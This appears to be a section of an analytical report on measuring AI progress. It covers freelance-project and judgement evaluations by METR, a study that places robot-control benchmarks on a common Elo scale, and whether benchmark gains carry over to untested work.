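GPT-6 Astra completed only a fifth of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*, where the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Its time horizon, read literally, would suggest a higher share, since it is about a working week at a 50% success rate. The difference is probably due to the type of work. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are mostly software, whereas many of the freelance projects produce something visual, and models still make mistakes about what is in a picture.

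The index also misses some of the difficulty of freelance work because it excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The agent never has to find out what a vague brief means. Epoch AI's test, which uses tasks from its own work, is closer to an ordinary job, and even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for an employee on it.

### Work that needs judgement

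Judgement is harder to test, since there may be no right answer to compare with. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff did not consider a single one useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. (METR had run Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as METR (2026) describes in its summary of that evaluation, and this may be the same test.)

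Models had improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier they were all "clearly below the bar", in METR's words, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps the bar marks a competent attempt, and a design has to be better than competent before a research group will spend months on it. Many human proposals would fail that test too, so the result should be compared with what METR's junior staff would produce.

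Earlier tests by METR suggest what goes wrong. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. Five months later, METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but this judgement covered only tasks with verifiable results.

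METR has few judgement tasks. Faisal quotes Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, telling MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". As a result, the update by Kinniment and colleagues shows only that models have improved at judgement and are still behind, not how fast they are improving.

### Robots

An AI model that can write a recipe can't necessarily control a robot well enough to chop an onion. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how fast robot control is improving. It combines results from four benchmarks in which one or two robot arms have to handle objects, and covers 395,092 trials of 44 control systems released between December 2022 and October 2026.

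Most of the systems ran on only one or two of the benchmarks, so Yang and colleagues linked the benchmarks on a single scale, as Epoch AI does for language models. Theirs is in Elo points, and

odds of success = capability / difficulty

To check the scale, the researchers hid a system's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predictions missed the average score by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points if the researchers had assumed the system would do as well as the rest.

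The best robot controller of October 2026, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, still fails about half of its attempts to pour balls into a vase. Its rating is 2,078, compared with 1,578 for RT-1, Google's controller from 2022. That 500-point lead means its odds of success are about 18 times as high, so it should succeed 95% of the time on a task that RT-1 managed half the time, such as putting an apple in a drawer.

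Progress sped up sharply in the middle of 2026. The best rating rose by about 70 points a year before June and has risen at a rate of about 730 a year since then. Only a few months of data support the second figure, but the original scores show the same change. On a hard version of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the best score stayed at 46% for over a year and then rose to 76% between August and October.

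| Benchmark | Released | Difficulty of the median task, Elo | Share of tasks the best system completes at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 1,024 | 96% or more |
| SimplerEnv | May 2024 | 1,471 | 96% or more |
| RoboTwin 2.0, harder version | June 2025 | 1,932 | 96% or more |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 2,250 | 44% |

General language models with no training on robots have begun to overtake the specialist systems. Software sends them the robot's camera images and carries out their commands. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, ranked 39th of the 44 systems. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later and using the same software, ranked sixth. Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late for the rankings, but Anthropic reports a score of 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. The language models did better than their ratings predicted on open-ended tasks and worse on tasks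 that need precision or many steps. This pattern is tentative because Yang and colleagues had detailed results for only three of the language models, all on one benchmark.

If the recent pace continues, Yang and colleagues expect the best system to saturate RoboDojo around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to January 2028. The forecast leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, so saturation may come sooner. But they count the benchmark as saturated when the best system succeeds at least half the time on 90% of the tasks, and a robot that fails half the time is too unreliable to clear a table. Robots also have to be reliable over many steps. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job on about 35% of attempts, unless it can notice its mistakes and recover.

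All four benchmarks are also simulations. A simulator can randomise the lighting and the position of objects, but it has to approximate how a wet glass slips or a towel folds, and nothing in it breaks permanently. The study is strong evidence that robot control is improving fast, but none of its 395,092 trials took place in a real home, so it is weak evidence about when a robot will be able to run a household.

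### Whether the gaps are closing or only the tests

Judging by the scores, the remaining weaknesses could be gone within a year or two. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best models went from under 1% to about 80% in eight months.

| Weakness | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on easy questions | Humanity's First Exam, all 16 right | 83.4%, model of September 2026 | 92.4%, model of November 2026 |
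| Reading clocks | ClockBench | 13.3%, September 2025 | 50.6%, spring 2026 |
| Whole projects | *Remote Labor Index* | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Controlling robots | RoboDojo, in simulation | 21%, July 2026 | 65%, November 2026 |
| Judgement | METR's evaluation-design task | "clearly below the bar", 2025 | "borderline above the bar", 2026 |

Training on similar tasks may have inflated some of these scores, but that is less likely for Humanity's First Exam. Its questions were new and mostly private, and the models that score 96% to 98% on a single attempt came out after the researchers finished collecting the questions.

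Tests may cover only the work that is easy to test. The newsletter *Understanding AI* points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* had to leave out benchmarks with ambiguous scoring, the *Remote Labor Index* leaves out interaction with clients, and the robot benchmarks don't test robots in homes. AI systems can therefore score 100% on the tests that remain while a large part of human work goes untested.

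Naam compared benchmark trends with figures from inside AI companies. By Faisal's account of those figures, staff at Google can count on an 80% success rate only for tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and staff at OpenAI only for tasks of about 16 minutes. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. These figures are biased too. Employees probably give better models harder jobs, and some of the jobs may be impossible for anyone, so a low success rate partly reflects the difficulty of the jobs.

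The two readings are the same for any task that comes with a score, but they differ on whether progress on such tasks carries over to others. There is good reason to expect that it carries over slowly. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, needs a quick and reliable way to tell good work from bad, just as a benchmark does. Developers therefore can't easily train a model on tasks that researchers can't test, and AI is likely to be improving least at the work that benchmarks don't measure.

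AI systems can still improve at tasks without direct training or automatic marking, however. GPT-6 Astra learned to control a robot arm without any robot training, and models got better at designing evaluations although no program can mark the designs. Some general ability must be carrying over in both cases. METR's judgement tasks could measure how much carries over if there were more of them and people did the same tasks under the same conditions. There are only a handful now, and nearly all the public evidence on the pace of improvement is a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar that METR's own staff set.
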